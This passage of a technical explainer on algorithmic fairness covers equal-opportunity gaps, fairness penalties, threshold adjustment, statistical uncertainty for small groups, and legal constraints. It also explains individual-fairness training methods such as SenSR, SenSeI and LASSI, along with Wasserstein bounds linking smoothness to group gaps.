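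prediction loss + λ × penalty for unfairness,

where a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. The gap itself makes an awkward penalty. It jumps when somebody crosses the threshold and stays flat otherwise, so it gives gradient-based training no direction to follow. Developers substitute something smoother.

In *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) penalize differences in average loss between groups, comparing only people with the same true outcome. For a qualified person, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to Y = 1. If the qualified members of one group have a higher average loss, the penalty raises the weight of their examples in training and lowers the weight of the other group's.

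Equalizing these losses can still leave unequal true positive rates, although Shen and colleagues argue that it roughly equalizes them. Suppose the model gives every qualified person in group B a probability of 0.6, while in group A it gives half of them 0.9 and half 0.4. The average loss is the same in both groups, because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6, so the penalty is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, all of group B's qualified people pass and only half of group A's do, a gap of 50 percentage points.

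They trained a model to tell happy tweets from sad ones, grouped by whether they were written in African American or Standard American English. In the 100,000 training tweets, 80% of those in African American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad. The test set had no such imbalance. Ordinary training produced a gap of 40.2 points, averaged over the two sentiments. The penalty reduced it to 10.8 and raised the F1 score, which here equals accuracy, from 72.1% to 75.0%. But reweighting the training tweets to remove the imbalance cut the gap to 14.7 points and raised the score to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not require the penalty.

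A penalty can also compare whole distributions of predictions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, use the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, which for two densities p and q is

D(p, q) = −log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² · ∫q²) ].

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. During training, the developer estimates it from the predictions in each small batch of examples.

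| Data and groups | Gap before | Reduction in gap | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 8.4 points | 73% | 85.6% | 83.3% |
| Adult (income), race | 9.3 points | 95% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| COMPAS (rearrest), sex | 11.4 points | 96% | 66.9% | 64.3% |
| COMPAS (rearrest), race | 19.4 points | 92% | 67.0% | 65.6% |

The penalty compares predictions for everyone in each group, qualified or not, so it aims at something closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity. It also narrowed the gap this much in the experiment, but that result isn't guaranteed. Four other penalties in the same experiment all widened the gap between men and women on the Adult data, and the one that directly penalized differences in average prediction more than doubled it. None of the four targeted the gap itself, and the main comparison didn't include threshold adjustment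 either.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a closer substitute for the gap, which replaces each yes-or-no decision with a steep S-shaped function of the score, centered on the threshold, so that people near the threshold count most. The paper proves that a penalty on raw probabilities can be close to zero while the real gap is close to 100 percentage points. It also proves that the error of the S-shaped version shrinks as the curve gets steeper.

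### Thresholds against training methods

Researchers long assumed that threshold adjustment was too simple to be the best method. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) identified two flaws in the comparisons behind that assumption. First, new methods often started from a more accurate model, so they would have performed better even if they handled fairness no better. Second, threshold adjustment usually had to achieve exact equality, while other methods were allowed to leave some difference between groups, which reduces accuracy less.

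Cruz and Hardt remove the first flaw by taking a model trained for fairness and choosing the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. They call this "unprocessing" and use it to see how good the underlying score is. They remove the second flaw with a version of threshold adjustment that allows any chosen difference in error rates. Allowing a small difference can also make the lottery unnecessary. In one of their examples, the best solution with a tolerance of five points uses only fixed thresholds.

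They trained 11,000 models in 11 settings. On each of five large census datasets, they combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods, including exponentiated gradient, and tried 50 configurations of each of the 20 resulting algorithms. They then picked the model that was most accurate after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds to every level of allowed difference. In all cases this matched or beat every other model, within the margin of error. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it modified.

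On three of the five datasets, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method. Such training can evidently improve a model's scores, but adjusting the thresholds on those scores was still the best way to use them.

The study measured equalized odds, not equal opportunity alone. It used only tabular data, where standard methods probably come close to the best possible score, and the near-optimality theorem predicts that adjusting thresholds afterwards will succeed under that condition. Cruz and Hardt note that theorists have constructed cases where this adjustment is not optimal, and they leave images and text for later work. The result therefore doesn't settle which method is best for tweets.

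*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a later benchmark of ten methods, reports mixed results for threshold adjustment. It did very well on yes-or-no predictions of who has public health insurance. Under the strictest limit on demographic parity for intersecting groups, it kept 78.3% accuracy, against 78.8% with no constraint. The only other method to meet that limit, exponentiated gradient, had 72.3% accuracy. But threshold adjustment did badly when its outputs were evaluated as scores. In the equal opportunity test with two groups, it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one about 70% of the time, while the best training methods kept the original 81%. Thresholds reduce a detailed score to a yes or a no, so a loan officer who wants to see the score before deciding loses useful information.

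Defrance and colleagues also trained models on people's guesses about how 856 students would do, then tested them on how the students really did. Fairness and accuracy rose together when measured against the real results, even though more fairness meant less accuracy when measured against the guesses. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the real results. Part of the accuracy that appears to be lost in closing a gap may therefore be an artifact of biased labels, as Blum and Stangl's theory would suggest.

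Work from 2026 mostly supports threshold adjustment. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested models trained on synthetic records, which developers generate to protect real people's privacy, and found that adjusting outputs after training reduced group disparities most reliably, though one of its three methods gave erratic results. Using one fairness method during training and another afterwards seems to add little. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), models given both generally performed between those given either one alone.

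### How many qualified people a measurement needs

All these methods rely on an estimate of the gap, and only qualified people contribute to it. In the applicant example, the standard error of the difference between the two true positive rates is

√(0.8 × 0.2/500 + 0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.039,

so the 95% confidence interval around the 20-point gap runs from about 12 to 28 points. Group B contributes most of the uncertainty. To bring the margin down to 5 points with the same data on group A, the bank would need about 730 qualified people from group B, or some 3,600 applicants.

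If group B had only 20 qualified people and the bank accepted 12, the measured gap would still be 20 points, but the interval would run from 42 points in group A's favor to 2 in group B's. Small samples also make fair classifiers look unfair, because the gap is an absolute difference, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If the true rate were 80% in both groups and group B had 20 qualified people, the average measured gap would be about 7 points.

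In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a standard threshold-adjustment tool in eight evaluations and measured the difference in error rates between the best-off and worst-off groups. Very small groups can make this measure misleading. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. For one model, the difference was 100 points, the largest possible, with these groups included and 30 points without them.

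The tool reduced differences in acceptance rates in 9 of the 14 cases where they had exceeded 20 points. Four of the five failures disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. In the fifth, the tool had chosen its thresholds on the same data used to train the model. The model, a random forest, had memorized that data, so its scores looked far more reliable for the students in it than for new ones, and the difference between the sexes grew from 24 to 36 points. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate data, the difference fell below 1 point. Developers should set thresholds on data the model has not seen.

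Estimation is hardest for intersectional groups, which combine several attributes, such as race, sex and age. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* divides one version of the Adult data into 228 such groups, with an average of about five qualified people each in the training set. In a group with five qualified people, the measured true positive rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. Even if none of the 228 groups differed from the rest, about 11 would still appear to differ at the usual 95% confidence level.

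The paper replaces the gap with a measure called significant excess, the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. It is 12 points in the applicant example, but zero if group B has 20 qualified people. A matching training method penalizes mainly the part of each group's difference that noise cannot explain. On the Adult data, both this method and an ordinary penalty could halve the average significant excess, but the new method gave a lower prediction loss, 0.383 against 0.411. On the small German Credit dataset, where almost no difference was statistically certain, the new method kept the loss at about 0.53, while strong penalties that ignored noise raised it to 0.69, the loss from giving everyone a 50% chance.

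This caution works against small groups. If a group has only five qualified members, even a large real gap will usually not be statistically significant, and the method then does little to help the group. More data on the group would help, but changing the penalty would not make up for the missing evidence.

### Knowing the group, and being allowed to use it

Adjusting thresholds by group requires knowing each applicant's group at the moment of decision. Lenders often don't, because American credit rules generally forbid them to ask about race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) describes a substitute in which a second model estimates the probability that an applicant belongs to each group, and the threshold shifts with that estimate. The best classifier of this kind cannot beat the best one that uses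 the group itself, since a developer who knows the group can always ignore it.

Even a lender or employer that knows each applicant's group may not be allowed to use it. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction, though it has no clause about cut-offs. A bank that refused a white applicant and accepted a black applicant with the same score would face an obvious claim of unequal treatment.

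A separate doctrine, disparate impact, once gave American lenders a legal reason to look for gaps. Under this doctrine, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification. *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Executive Order 14281, April 23, 2025) set out to end this liability as far as possible. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the disparate-impact rules that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991 still stand.

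In credit, disparate-impact liability rested more heavily on regulation. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule published in April 2026 effectively ends that liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule also restricts for-profit lenders' use of characteristics such as race in special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on July 21, 2026, though it was unclear at publication whether courts would accept the Bureau's reading of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. American lenders are now under less legal pressure to close the gap, and the rule gives them no more freedom to close it by setting different thresholds by race.

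European Union law creates similar obstacles. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits treating people less favorably because of their racial or ethnic origin in services open to the public, although member states may adopt measures to compensate for disadvantage. A 2004 directive does much the same for sex. In the Test-Achats case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts processing data on race and ethnicity, and the AI Act provides only a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias.

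Training methods avoid part of the problem. The penalty that Shen and colleagues use requires group labels only for the training examples, and the finished model applies one rule to everybody. The model that Liu and colleagues define takes the group as an input, so it also requires a label for every new applicant. Both methods depend on collecting group labels for training. A model can be trained to treat similar individuals alike without those labels, so if this approach does narrow the gap, it is attractive where the direct methods are illegal or the data don't exist.

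## What does it mean to give similar people similar representations?

Whether a developer can train a model without group labels to treat similar people alike depends on who counts as similar and which part of the model has to treat them alike.

Dwork and colleagues gave the principle its standard form. Their classifier M assigns each person x a set of chances, for example a 70% chance of acceptance and a 30% chance of rejection. For every two people x and y, they require

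D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d is the similarity metric and D measures how far apart the two sets of chances are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between the two acceptance probabilities, so people at distance 0.1 may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, and later papers usually write it with a constant:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y).

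A smaller L makes the rule stricter. Dwork and colleagues don't need L because they build the scale into the metric, which puts very similar people near distance 0 and very different people near 1.

The rule applies to chances of acceptance because decisions made without a lottery are too coarse for it. Without a lottery, two people's chances differ by either 0 or 1, so the original rule would let a bank treat them differently only if the distance between them was at least 1. An ordinary threshold breaks the rule whenever two similar applicants score on opposite sides of the threshold.

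A bank could satisfy the rule by giving every applicant the same chance of a loan, which would be useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the rule. They show that finding it is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. Suppose the bank earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses one on a default. It expects to gain 0.4 from an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying and to lose 0.2 on one with a 40% chance. Without the rule, it would accept the first and refuse the second. If the metric puts them 0.3 apart, their chances of acceptance can differ by at most 0.3, so the bank does best by always accepting the first and accepting the second 70% of the time.

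The metric doesn't determine who should be accepted. Given a metric for creditworthiness, one advertiser can target people with good credit and another can target people with poor credit, and both can follow the rule. Dwork and colleagues also proved that the rule limits how far two groups' acceptance rates can differ, but the limit depends on how far apart the groups are under the metric.

### Encoders, classifiers and noise

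An encoder turns a person's data x into a representation, the vector z, and a classifier turns z into a score s. Papers use "smooth" for either stage, and also for adding random noise between them.

An encoder is smooth if similar people get nearby vectors:

‖z(x) − z(y)‖ ≤ L₁ · d(x, y).

A classifier is smooth if nearby vectors get similar scores:

|s(z) − s(z′)| ≤ L₂ · ‖z − z′‖.

Together, the two conditions limit the difference between two people's scores to L₁ · L₂ · d(x, y). If training halves L₁ but the classifier becomes twice as steep, the limit does not change. An encoder could bring all pairs closer together by dividing every vector by 100, and a logistic regression could undo this by multiplying its weights by 100. Short distances between similar people's representations therefore mean little unless something fixes the scale of the representation or limits the steepness of the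 classifier.

Adding noise to the representation can set a fixed scale for the distances between people. Dwork and colleagues showed that if a person's result is drawn at random in a way that satisfies their rule, any later step that uses only that result satisfies it too. Suppose the encoder adds normally distributed noise to each coordinate of the vector. If two people's vectors are half the noise's standard deviation apart, the distributions of their noisy vectors overlap so much that no classifier, however steep, can give them acceptance rates that differ by more than 20 percentage points. At two standard deviations, the limit is 68 points.

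Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, use this kind of noise for a different purpose. They consider a company that releases representations without knowing which classifiers others will train on them. The company wants to certify, using only a sample of people, that none of those classifiers can accept two groups at very different rates. If the encoder gives every distinct person a distinct vector, there are populations in which the representation reveals group membership perfectly but an audit of the sample finds nothing. Adding noise spreads each person's vector over a region, and these regions overlap, so a sample gives a reasonably accurate picture of the whole distribution.

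Their guarantee depends on the ratio r of the longest vector's length to the standard deviation of the noise. For a suitable auditor, the average error in estimating the largest possible difference in acceptance rates is at most

2 · exp(r²/2) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people sampled from the two groups. With 10,000 people from each, the limit is about 7 points if r is 1 and 30 points if r is 2. The theorem is about demographic parity, though Gitiaux and Rangwala mention that their results extend to equal opportunity. The noise does not itself make the groups alike. A separate constraint on the encoder does that, and the noise makes it possible to check the result.

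### Distances that ignore sex

The most common measure of distance between vectors is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between them. Requiring a model to be smooth in Euclidean distance differs from requiring it to be smooth in a metric that ignores sex.

Suppose a bank records each applicant's repayment score and a code for sex, 1 for women and 0 for men. Ann and Bob both have a repayment score of 1.0, and Carol, like Ann, is a woman but has a score of 0.6. In Euclidean distance, Ann is 1 away from Bob and 0.4 away from Carol. With L = 0.5, the bank may give Bob a chance of acceptance 50 percentage points higher than Ann's only because he is a man, while Ann's and Carol's chances may differ by at most 20 points. If the metric ignores the code for sex, Ann and Bob are at distance 0 and must have the same chance. Dwork and colleagues' definition allows such a metric because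 it lets two different people be at distance 0.

Deleting the column for sex does not achieve the same thing, since other columns can reveal it, such as one in a census record that lists someone as a husband or a wife. The metric has to ignore any combination of features that carries information about sex. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, call two people who are close under such a metric "comparable" instead of similar, because they may differ greatly in sex or race.

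Yurochkin and colleagues tested both kinds of distance on a classifier that labels words as positive or negative. They trained it on standard word vectors for words such as "smart" and "anxiety", then had it score 94 first names. Names should be neutral, but the ordinary classifier scored white-sounding names much higher than African American ones. The differences below are in log-odds, so a difference of 7 means the odds of a positive label are about 1,100 times as high.

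| Training | Difference by race | Difference by sex | Accuracy on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.01 | 5.59 | 95% |
| Robust to small changes in Euclidean distance | 3.88 | 1.42 | 94% |
| Robust to changes that the metric ignores | 0.30 | 0.19 | 94% |

General smoothness reduced the difference by race, but more than half of it remained. Training with the metric that ignores names removed almost all of the difference, without lowering accuracy any further.

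### Where the metric comes from

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organization to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also allowed for adjusting it between groups. If one group has had less access to good schools, its members' raw test scores may understate their potential. A fairer metric might then treat the strongest students of that group as close to the strongest students of the other, even if their scores differ. Dwork and colleagues compared this to colleges adding points to disadvantaged applicants' test scores.

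However, few people can state the distance between two applicants as a number, and later work requires less information from them. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* assumes that a metric exists but that the learning algorithm can query it only a limited number of times. Lahoti and colleagues ask only which pairs of people are equally deserving. Successful researchers in programming languages typically have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, but an experienced recruiter can recognize two people from these fields as equally strong without a formula for converting their citations.

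When even that comparison is too hard, Lahoti and colleagues rank each group separately and link people in the same quantile, such as the top tenth of the women with the top tenth of the men. This assumes that equal rank within a group means equal merit. In the applicant example, where 50% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, a perfect ranking would put only qualified people in the top two tenths of both groups. But in the next three tenths, the method would link qualified people in group A with unqualified people in group B. If base rates really differ, quantile links therefore move a model toward demographic parity and away from equal opportunity. If they differ only because the records are biased, the links may correct the error.

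Another way to get pairs of similar people is to change a person's group-related features and leave the rest alone. In a well-known experiment, economists sent fictitious resumes with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. Resumes with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African American names. *SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) applies the same idea to text by swapping male and female pronouns in short biographies, or by turning "Some people are gay" into "Some people are straight". It then finds the main directions in which such edits move a text's vector and defines a distance that ignores those directions. Swapping only the pronouns leaves a biography's other clues to sex in place. It also compares a person with an edited copy of themselves rather than with a real person from the other group.

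Researchers can also use group labels to learn which directions a metric should ignore. Yurochkin and colleagues fit a model that predicts group from the features, and then remove the directions that this model relies on. The labels are needed only to build the metric, and can come from a small part of the training data. On the Adult income data, they remove the columns for sex and race and the combination of other features that best predicts sex. Removing that combination can discard useful information. If men in the data work longer hours, the combination will include hours worked, and the metric will partly ignore a feature that also helps predict income.

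The choice of examples matters too, because a metric can fit its own examples very closely and generalize poorly. In the word experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues learned the directions from a list of about 11,000 popular baby names in New York City, without using anyone's race or sex. They also tried an "expert" metric built from the 94 test names, which reduced the differences between names even further, to 0.11 by race and 0.04 by sex. But on a pair of sentences about going out for Italian or Mexican food, the expert metric left a difference of 1.11, compared with 0.23 for the metric learned from the longer list.

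### Five training methods

The methods below differ in what they keep steady and in which part of the model they constrain. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) proposes the most recent of them.

| Method | What training keeps steady | Part constrained | Group labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR (Yurochkin and colleagues) | Prediction loss on comparable inputs | Classifier | Only if the metric needs them |
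| SenSeI (Yurochkin and Sun) | Outputs for comparable inputs | Classifier | Only if the metric needs them |
| Pairwise fair representations (Lahoti and colleagues) | Vectors of linked people | Encoder | For quantile links, not for judged pairs |
| LASSI (*Latent Space Smoothing*) | Vectors for edited versions of one image, then the decision | Both | To find the direction of the edit |
| Local predictive consistency (Zhao and Ng) | Each prediction, relative to the average of its neighbors | Classifier | To find directions to remove from the data |

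#### SenSR: training on the worst comparable input

SenSR, short for sensitive subspace robustness, resembles an audit that continues throughout training. An imaginary auditor changes the training examples so as to make the model perform as badly as possible, and the model learns to perform well anyway. The objective is

minimize over models h: the maximum of E_P[loss(h)] over all P with W(P, Pₙ) ≤ ε.

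Here Pₙ is the training data, P is the auditor's altered version of it, and W is the smallest average squared distance, under the metric, that examples must move to turn Pₙ into P. Changes in the ignored directions add nothing to W, while all others count toward the limit ε. The auditor cannot change the labels.

In practice, training repeats four steps. It draws a small batch of examples. For each example x with label y, it searches for the altered input x* that maximizes loss(x*, y) − λ · d(x, x*)², where λ sets the penalty for moving away from x. It raises λ if the average move exceeded the allowed limit and lowers it otherwise. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered inputs, using the original labels.

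Suppose the data contain a woman who earns over $50,000, and the model would underestimate her income if her record had more of the features typical of women. The search finds that altered record, and the model has to learn to predict a high income from it too. Yurochkin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this training produces an individually fair model if the available models include one that is both fair and accurate.

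#### SenSeI: penalizing differences in output

SenSR looks only for changes that make predictions worse. Suppose the model gives a qualified woman a score of 0.80 and would give the same person 0.95 if the record said she was a man. Changing her record to a man's would lower the loss, so SenSR's search passes over it. SenSeI, or sensitive set invariance, would count the 15-point difference. Its objective is

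prediction loss + ρ · R(h),

where R(h) is the largest average difference in output that a search can find by pairing each person with a comparable input. The pairs may be at most ε apart on average, and ρ sets the weight on fairness.

The steps are much the same as before, except that the search maximizes the difference between the two outputs minus λ times the distance between the inputs. The update then lowers the ordinary loss on the real example and, separately, the difference between the outputs. R(h) doesn't use the labels, so a model that gives everyone the same score has a penalty of zero. Only the prediction loss rules out such a model.

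The penalty controls an average, so some people's scores can still differ greatly from those of similar people. Yurochkin and Sun prove a limit on how many. If R(h) is 2 points, at most 10% of people can have a counterpart within distance ε whose score differs from theirs by 20 points or more.

One experiment measured how often a toxic-comment detector gave the same label to all 50 versions of a comment, each with different identity words. The detector did so for 62% of comments with ordinary training, 73% with SenSR and 77% with SenSeI. A simpler method, which penalizes differences in output under random word swaps, reached 76%, so SenSeI's search for the worst case added little here.

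In these text experiments, SenSR and SenSeI train a network on top of fixed word or sentence vectors. Training doesn't move the vectors for "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" closer together, but the network learns to ignore the difference between them. Its inner layers may bring the two sentences closer, but the objective only requires similar outputs. The results are therefore evidence about giving similar people similar scores, and only indirect evidence about giving them similar representations.

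#### Pairwise fair representations: pulling linked people together

Lahoti and colleagues do constrain the representation itself. Their method starts with two graphs, networks in which each point is a person. One links people who are near neighbors in the original data, leaving out protected attributes, and the other links people judged equally deserving. The encoder minimizes

(1 − γ) · Σ wᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + γ · Σ fᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖².

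The weight wᵢⱼ is larger for closer neighbors, and fᵢⱼ is 1 for an equally deserving pair and 0 for others. A linked pair whose vectors are 2 apart adds four times as much to the sum as a linked pair 1 apart, and an unlinked pair adds nothing. Such a sum is called a graph Laplacian penalty, after a matrix that records each person's links. The number γ sets how much the fairness graph counts. Giving everyone the same vector would make the sum zero, so an extra constraint prevents that solution.

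The encoder is linear, z = Vᵀx, which makes the problem easy to solve exactly. The columns of V are the directions in the data along which linked people differ least. Suppose every fairness link joins a machine learning researcher to a programming languages researcher with 700 fewer citations. If only these links counted, the best direction would be the number of citations, minus 700 for anyone in machine learning, because linked people would then have the same value. The encoder can make this correction only if the data include a person's field or something that reveals it.

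Lahoti and colleagues then train an ordinary logistic regression on z, without constraining its steepness. The method needs no fairness judgments about new applicants, because it applies V directly to their data.

Group information can still enter through the graph. In the simulated admissions data where Lahoti and colleagues found balanced error rates, a program stood in for the human judge. It used a separate prediction model for each group and declared two applicants similar if their predicted chances fell in the same quantile, so a way of comparing the groups was already built into its judgments. The program judged 5,538 of the 360,000 possible pairs.

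#### LASSI: editing images and certifying the result

For photographs, distance between pixels says little about whether two people are similar. LASSI, the method in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, uses a generative model called Glow, which turns an image into a vector and can turn any such vector back into an image. Averaging the vectors of faces labeled as pale, and subtracting the average of the others, gives a direction a. Moving a face's vector v along a changes the skin tone in the picture. The method counts as similar every image on the line

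v + t · a, with |t| ≤ ε.

An encoder R then maps Glow's vectors to the final representation. Its training objective is

λ₁ · classification loss + λ₂ · max ‖R(v) − R(v′)‖ + λ₃ · reconstruction loss,

where v′ ranges over the line. To estimate the maximum, training samples random points on the line and takes the one whose representation is farthest away. The reconstruction loss is optional, and preserves information for tasks that the developer cannot foresee. The encoder also standardizes its outputs, so it cannot shrink every vector to make the middle term small.

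The next stage trains a classifier on these representations with random noise added, which makes it less sensitive to small changes. Certification then combines two statistical techniques. Center smoothing runs the encoder on many noisy copies of v, takes the center of the outputs, and computes a radius around it that contains the smoothed representation of every similar image. Randomized smoothing runs the classifier on many noisy copies of that center, takes the majority decision, and computes a second radius within which that decision cannot change. If the first radius is smaller than the second, every similar image gets the same decision, with a probability that the developer can set as close to 1 as they want.

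On the task of recognizing smiles in celebrity photographs, this raised the share of faces with a certificate for skin tone from 0.6% to 98.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. The starting figure depended heavily on the metric. It was 34.0% under ordinary training when the skin-tone direction was found another way and the limit on how far to move along it was different. The first direction was the difference between two averages, which can pick up other traits that tend to go with pale skin, so moving along it may have changed more than skin tone.

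A LASSI certificate compares each face only with edited versions of itself. It places no limit on how differently the classifier treats two real people, even if both are qualified. The paper states that the method does not guarantee group fairness.

#### Local predictive consistency: comparing people with their neighbors

Zhao and Ng argue that comparing people pair by pair can be too strict, because a few difficult pairs may force large changes to the whole model. They compare each person's prediction f(xᵢ) with a weighted average over nearby people instead:

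rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ f(xⱼ).

The weights Pᵢⱼ sum to 1, are larger for closer neighbors, and are zero for people beyond a distance τ. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times the average of rᵢ². Before training, Zhao and Ng average the features of each group in the training data and remove the directions along which those averages differ. This step requires group labels, although the model never receives the group as an input.

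If every pair of neighbors satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L, no residual rᵢ can exceed L · τ. The reverse doesn't hold, because differences can cancel. A person with a predicted chance of 50% and two equally close neighbors at 20% and 80% has a residual of zero, although each neighbor's prediction differs by 30 points. The residual would still be zero if one of those neighbors were a man and the other a woman. Someone with no neighbors also has a residual of zero, which is no evidence about fairness either way. On the Adult data, 1.5% of the test set had no neighbors, and on a small set of heart attack patients, at least a quarter had none.

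On Adult, Zhao and Ng compared methods by the share of people whose prediction differed from the neighborhood average by more than half a percentage point. It was 50% for SenSR and 19% for SenSeI. At settings chosen to match SenSeI, the new penalty reached 18%, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for high and low earners) of 73.7%, compared with SenSeI's 71.0%. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because that method is trained on the quantity being measured. A standard graph Laplacian penalty on pairs of predictions did almost as well, with 18% and 73.5%.

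Zhao and Ng also directly measured the difference between the two people in each pair, so differences in opposite directions could not cancel out. On Adult, predictions for two neighbors in the graph were 26 points apart on average under ordinary training. At the strongest setting of the new penalty, they were still 20 points apart.

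## When does smoothness guarantee a small gap?

If the qualified members of two groups are close together under the similarity metric, a smooth enough model must accept them at nearly the same rate. Dwork and colleagues proved a version of this for demographic parity. Restricting it to qualified people gives the strongest argument that treating similar people alike narrows the gap. The argument holds regardless of how the model computes its scores.

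### From pairs of people to groups

The Wasserstein distance between two groups, W1, is the least average distance that members of one group would have to move for both groups to occupy the same positions in the same proportions. Dwork and colleagues, who call it the earthmover distance, proved that if a classifier follows their rule for every pair of people, the two groups' acceptance rates can differ by at most W1.

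The theorem applies to any two collections of people, so it also applies to the qualified members of group A and the qualified members of group B. With a Lipschitz constant L it becomes

gap ≤ L · W1,

where W1 is now the distance between the qualified members only.

The proof works by pairing people. Let a(x) be the chance that the model accepts person x, and d(x, y) the distance between x and y. Choose any plan that pairs the qualified people in group A with those in group B. The groups can differ in size. In the applicant example, with 500 qualified people in group A and 200 in group B, each person in group B gets two and a half partners, sharing one of them with somebody else. Each group's true positive rate is the average of a over its qualified members, so the difference between the rates is the average of a(x) − a(y) over the pairs. Therefore

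gap = |average of a(x) − a(y)| ≤ average of |a(x) − a(y)| ≤ L × average of d(x, y).

Ignoring the signs cannot lower the average, because differences in opposite directions no longer cancel. Smoothness limits each pair's difference to L times the distance between them. This holds for every plan, including the one with the smallest average distance, W1.

Suppose three qualified people in group A have creditworthiness 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, three in group B have 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and L is 1. Pairing them from lowest to highest gives distances of 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which average 0.067, so the gap is at most 6.7 percentage points. Pairing 0.6 with 0.8, 0.7 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 0.7 gives a correct but weaker bound of 20 points. A model that accepts each person with a chance equal to their creditworthiness has true positive rates of 73.3% and 66.7%, so its gap equals the 6.7-point bound.

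Dwork and colleagues showed that if no two people are more than 1 apart, there is always a smooth classifier whose gap equals the bound. Finding the most unequal smooth classifier and finding the transport plan with the shortest average distance are dual linear programs, so they have the same optimal value. A developer who knows only that the model is smooth therefore cannot promise a gap smaller than the bound. The actual gap may be much smaller, since a bank that gives everyone the same chance has no gap. It can also rise while the bound falls.

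Smoothness can guarantee equal opportunity in cases where it cannot guarantee demographic parity. Suppose the metric places every qualified applicant at 1 and every unqualified applicant at 0. In the applicant example, 50% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, so making one group's distribution match the other's means moving 30% of its members a distance of 1. W1 between the whole groups is therefore 0.3, and with L = 1 their acceptance rates can differ by up to 30 percentage points. But the qualified members of both groups are all at 1, so W1 between them is zero and their true positive rates must be equal.

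The same argument shows how much a training penalty can limit the gap. Yurochkin and Sun's SenSeI limits R, the largest average difference in output that a search can find by pairing each person with a comparable input. The search could pair every qualified person in group A with a counterpart in group B, at the smallest possible average distance, and everybody else with themselves. In the applicant example, the qualified members of group A are a quarter of all applicants, so if R is 2 points, their chances differ from their counterparts' by at most 8 points on average. The gap is then also at most 8 points. This holds only if the pairing is close enough to be allowed in the search. If SenSeI allows an average distance of ε over all applicants, W1 between the qualified members of the two groups can be at most 4ε.

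A developer can train such a model without group labels, but cannot calculate W1 between the qualified members of two groups without knowing who belongs to each group and who is qualified. Anyone with that information could measure the gap directly. Without it, the developer can use the theorem as a reason to expect a small gap only if they have some other reason to think the groups' qualified members are close.

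### A metric that ignores group

The theorem is most useful when the groups differ only in ways that the metric ignores. Suppose each applicant is described by two numbers, where the first only indicates the applicant's group and the second measures ability to repay. Every qualified applicant in group A has (0, 1), and every qualified applicant in group B has (3, 1).

The two sets of applicants are 3 apart in Euclidean distance, so even a very smooth model can accept them at very different rates. If the chance of acceptance starts at 20% and rises by 20 points per unit of the first number, the model accepts 20% of the qualified people in group A and 80% of those in group B. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.2, so the bound on the gap is 0.2 × 3, or 60 points, which equals the actual gap.

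Now suppose the metric counts only the second number. The qualified applicants are then all at distance 0 from one another, so W1 is zero and the gap must be zero however large L is. An encoder that is smooth under this metric must map them all to the same vector. Any classifier that uses only that vector gives them the same score, so the gap is zero even with a hard threshold.

A small difference in the second number has only a small effect. If the qualified applicants in group B were at (3, 0.9), W1 would be 0.1, and with L = 1 the gap could be at most 10 points.

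In this example, the metric can leave out group membership without losing useful information. But some features, such as hours worked, can both indicate a person's sex and help predict income. A metric that includes such a feature keeps the groups apart, which weakens the guarantee.

### What a hard threshold does

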